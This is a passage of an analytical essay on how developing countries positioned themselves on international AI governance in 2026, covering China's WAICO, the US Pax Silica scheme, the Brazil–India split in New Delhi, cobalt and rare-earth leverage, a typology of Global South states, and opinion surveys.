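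The Finnish-Norwegian appeal doesn't include any country's reasons for signing, but South Africa's are easy to infer. Eight days earlier, at the BRICS summit in New Delhi, President Cyril Ramaphosa had warned of AI that helps people build biological weapons and of systems that humans may struggle to control. SAnews' *SA calls for global oversight of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that he proposed a BRICS mechanism for independent scientific evaluation of AI, with mandatory reporting of serious incidents and safeguards that strengthen as capability increases. These proposals are close to those in the appeal, but he also wanted "simultaneous investment" in developing countries' own AI capacity.

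Ramaphosa also counters the suspicion that safety is a rich countries' agenda, because he raised AI safety in a forum with no Western members. His evidence did come from the West: he asked the summit to listen to the developers of the most powerful systems and endorsed the call by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, for outside audits. A sceptic could object that those developers have a commercial interest in how governments respond. Ramaphosa's proposal would partly address this by having independent scientists do the evaluating.

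Kenya's signature fits its earlier conduct. In 2024 it was the only African country among the founders of an international network of AI safety institutes. In the same week as its signature, it also signed a declaration with Anthropic on cooperation in responsible AI and research, days after the company had named Kenya in a report on threats (Whitehead (2026), in *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic*). President William Ruto thus asked for outside control of frontier companies while seeking help from one of them. These aims are compatible, since a country that depends on a company's models has more reason to want someone else to test them. But a government that hopes for more help from a company may hesitate to criticise it.

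The Emirates, Bahrain and Singapore may have a partly commercial motive. All three want to host advanced AI, and common testing standards could reassure American suppliers that it is safe to sell to their data centres.

### What China and the United States offer

China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025 and launched it a year later, with headquarters in Shanghai and 29 founding members. Under the plan China described in 2025, the organisation would promote joint innovation, help developing countries close the gap in AI, and coordinate national rules and standards. The plan did not include inspections or limits on training runs, so WAICO resembles the IAEA's technical cooperation without the safeguards.

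China has also promised 5,000 training places over five years. If the other 28 members shared them equally, each would get about 36 a year. That could make a real difference in a small ministry if the trainees stayed in their jobs. But it falls far short of the lasting support for universities and research centres that the G77 requested, and it does not supply chips.

Many BRICS countries joined the Shanghai-based organisation but India did not, according to *The geopolitics of AI* (2026), an Indian opinion article in The Week. *The geopolitics of AI* suggests that India stayed out because of security concerns and geopolitical alignment, and warns that it may lose influence over AI rules. Both reasons are plausible. Indian and Chinese soldiers have died fighting on the disputed border, and China blocks India's entry to the Nuclear Suppliers Group. India also presents itself as a leader of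 the global South, which would be harder to do inside an organisation based in China.

The warning about isolation seems exaggerated. Even if every founding member belonged to the G77, 105 of the bloc's 134 listed states would have stayed out, although an offer of training without inspectors should have been easy for them to accept. Some may be waiting to see what the organisation does, or may not want to choose between China and the United States.

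American offers are more valuable but more selective. In July 2025 President Trump ordered a programme to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips and data systems to models and applications. Pax Silica, the American-led supply chain initiative, had 12 signatories by February 2026, chosen for what they could supply to the AI industry (Dias, *How Brazil's AI Governance Vision Got Sidelined at the India Summit*, 2026). India joined that month, and Singapore and the Emirates are also members. On 17 June, five days after Washington cut off foreign access to Fable, the G7 countries, none of them developing, discussed a scheme to give "trusted partners" access to advanced American models (News Times, *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*, 2026).

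Chad could expect some training places from China, but it has little that would qualify it for Pax Silica. India can choose whether to join. Joining brings it closer to American chips and models, and Washington has informally assured India that it will keep the technology it already has. But joining also makes India dependent on a government that has shown it can withdraw access overnight.

Neither power's offer limits its own developers. Trump told the Assembly in September that his government would have nothing to do with a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to Xinhua. A developing government that wants technology soon can get some from China or America without waiting for a treaty. This weakens one argument for a grand bargain on AI, because the access a treaty promises has to be better than what its members can already get bilaterally. But a partner scheme can exclude a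 country for any reason, so the states with the weakest bilateral prospects have the most to gain from a treaty that guarantees access to all.

### Brazil and India in New Delhi

At the AI Impact Summit in February 2026, two governments that use similar language about sovereignty acted on it differently. Lula came to New Delhi to argue for the UN and against the power of large technology companies. In a speech that Dias quotes, he said that if only a few control the algorithms and the infrastructure, the result is "domination".

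Brazil and India set a target of $20 billion in trade within five years and agreed to cooperate on critical minerals. Brazil has these minerals in abundance, and India wants to depend less on China for them. The two countries also signed a digital partnership that covers public infrastructure and large language models.

Lula achieved much less on governance. The summit's declaration calls for cooperation among governments, companies and other groups, and doesn't mention the UN or multilateralism. Lula endorsed it, though he was reportedly reluctant. James Görgen, a Brazilian public policy specialist, argued that the text allows large companies and major states to settle the rules between them, while the global South supplies data and buys the products.

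India then joined Pax Silica, and Brazil was not involved. Rafael Zanatta, director of the digital rights group Data Privacy Brasil, told Dias that Modi had spent the past year on industrial policy that suits both India and the United States, covering minerals, chips, data centres and training. On this reading, India seeks sovereignty by building an industry, with American help if necessary, while Brazil seeks it through rules that would restrain the companies.

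Brazil and India both court American companies. During the summit Lula met Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, and described his plans to attract data centres. A 2025 study cited by Dias found that Brazilian public bodies had spent more than $200 million on Google products in three and a half years. The two governments differ more over who should write the rules, which would matter in treaty talks. The United States could perhaps win India over with chips and a seat among the rule-makers, but Brazil would also want UN bodies open to all states to be in charge.

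### Minerals as leverage

South Africa and the Democratic Republic of Congo would rather bargain with their minerals. When Congo's prime minister, Judith Suminwa Tuluka, brought up cobalt in the Assembly, she also backed the UN's proposed capacity fund and said that "the digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide". Ramaphosa had told BRICS that "beneficiation of minerals must take place at source", meaning that African countries should process the ore themselves.

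Congo mines about three-quarters of the world's cobalt and has shown that this gives it leverage over the market. In February 2025 it suspended exports because prices had collapsed. The price had more than doubled by October, when Congo replaced the suspension with quotas.

Congo would find it hard to turn its cobalt into influence over AI. Most cobalt goes into batteries for cars and phones, so an export ban would hurt carmakers long before it hurt an AI laboratory. Battery makers can also switch to cobalt-free designs, and high prices encourage them to. Most Congolese cobalt goes to China for refining, so a ban would affect China sooner than the United States.

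China's success with rare earths suggests that Ramaphosa is right about processing. Its strength comes more from refining and magnet-making than from its mines. When it tightened export licences in October 2025, the United States agreed within weeks to suspend an extension of its own export controls, and China suspended the new licences in return. A country that only ships ore can't apply pressure so precisely. Building refineries takes years and requires cheap electricity and a lot of capital, both of which Congo lacks.

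Governments with critical minerals can take different positions on AI rules. Milei also listed these minerals among Argentina's attractions, alongside energy and talent, but he wants to use them to bring in companies under light regulation. Congo signed a strategic partnership on minerals with the United States in December 2025, which gives it some influence in Washington but also something to lose if it makes demands there. Such individual deals could weaken a common African position, because each exporter can gain by settling early.

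### Which interests explain the splits

Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, offer a more systematic explanation, sorting countries by what their governments can do and what they want AI governance to achieve. They treat capability as primary because it limits a government's choices, and they measure it by infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They identify four types of country. Most African Union members put development first. South-East Asian countries balance rules against growth. India, Brazil, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates try to shape their own technology and rules. Pacific and Caribbean islands mostly work within frameworks that others have built.

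The typology explains well why Jaishankar talks about national models and Chad's minister talks about means. It is worse at predicting which governments support control of frontier AI, as their conduct in 2026 shows. The table gives each African and South-East Asian country the type assigned to its region.

| State | Type | Backed the appeal at launch? | Other conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kenya | Development first | Yes | Declaration with Anthropic |
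| Nigeria | Development first | No | Rejected "paranoia" about AI |
| Singapore | Balancing rules | Yes | In Pax Silica |
| Indonesia | Balancing rules | No | Asked for "capacity before compliance" |
| Emirates | Shaping sovereignty | Yes | In Pax Silica; buys American chips under licence |
| India | Shaping sovereignty | No | In Pax Silica; outside WAICO |
| Brazil | Shaping sovereignty | No | Outside Pax Silica; wants UN rules |
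| Barbados | Working within others' frameworks | No | Wants rules that every state can shape |

Three of the four types contain both a backer and a non-backer. Seven or eight countries are too few to refute a typology, and signing an appeal requires little commitment. Still, capability alone doesn't determine whether a country backs the appeal. Kenya and Nigeria face similar shortages of computing power, but Kenya had already joined international work on AI safety. Domestic politics also matters a lot, since a different Argentine president might well have given a different speech. Barbados doesn't behave much like a country that accepts frameworks written by others.

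Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai, the Chinese host of the UN's network of AI centres, and prepared their study for the 2026 World AI Conference. They describe American influence in terms of export controls and dominant companies, and China's as an "alternative cooperative narrative". They conclude that inclusion depends on "capability provision", not on representation in negotiations. That conclusion suits China's government, whose new organisation provides training. Training would not give Mottley and South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, the part in writing the rules that they asked for.

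Other parts of the study are less convenient for China. Cai and Guan expect the global South to cooperate loosely on particular problems, such as affordable computing power, open models and data in local languages, and they reject the idea that it will soon form a third pole in AI governance. They also recommend contract terms that prevent suppliers from locking customers in, which would apply to Huawei as much as Microsoft. Their forecast fits the events of September 2026 well. The G77 can agree on money and access because nearly all its members gain from both, but a cap on training would divide them because their industrial hopes, suppliers and fears differ.

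### Whether governments speak for their experts and publics

A government's speech at the UN is a poor guide to what its own specialists think. MK, the Indian commentator who wants a limited agreement with inspections, favors much more restraint than the Indian government does. In Kenya, the government and specialists are closer. Abungu and colleagues argued in 2023 that countries outside the leading group could affect catastrophic risk, and Ruto's signature is consistent with that. Brazilian civil society groups found the New Delhi declaration too aspirational to be effective, so they wanted more of what Lula had asked for.

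Latin American AI researchers who met in Montevideo in March 2023 signed a declaration asking for risk assessment before companies deploy AI products. Argentine President Javier Milei's promise not to regulate in advance directly contradicts it. But the declaration may not reflect wider opinion in the field, because people who sign declarations already care about the subject and engineers who want lighter rules rarely organise petitions.

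Surveys cover public opinion more broadly, though not on the question that matters most here. In a 2025 University of Melbourne and KPMG study of 47 countries, 57 per cent of people in emerging economies were willing to trust AI, against 39 per cent in advanced ones, so Shettima's optimism is probably popular in Nigeria. But about 70 per cent of respondents across all the countries thought AI needed regulation, so optimism about AI doesn't imply opposition to regulating it. The study relied on online panels, which in poorer countries overrepresent educated city dwellers.

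The Pew Research Center's 2025 survey of 25 countries found that 89 per cent of Indians trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, which supports Jaishankar's preference for national control. In Brazil, about half of adults were more concerned than excited about AI, which fits Lula's warnings. Across the 25 countries, a median of 37 per cent trusted the United States to regulate AI and 27 per cent trusted China, so a treaty run jointly by those two governments would start with little public confidence. However, respondents were not asked whether they would give up their country's right to train large models if every other country did the same.
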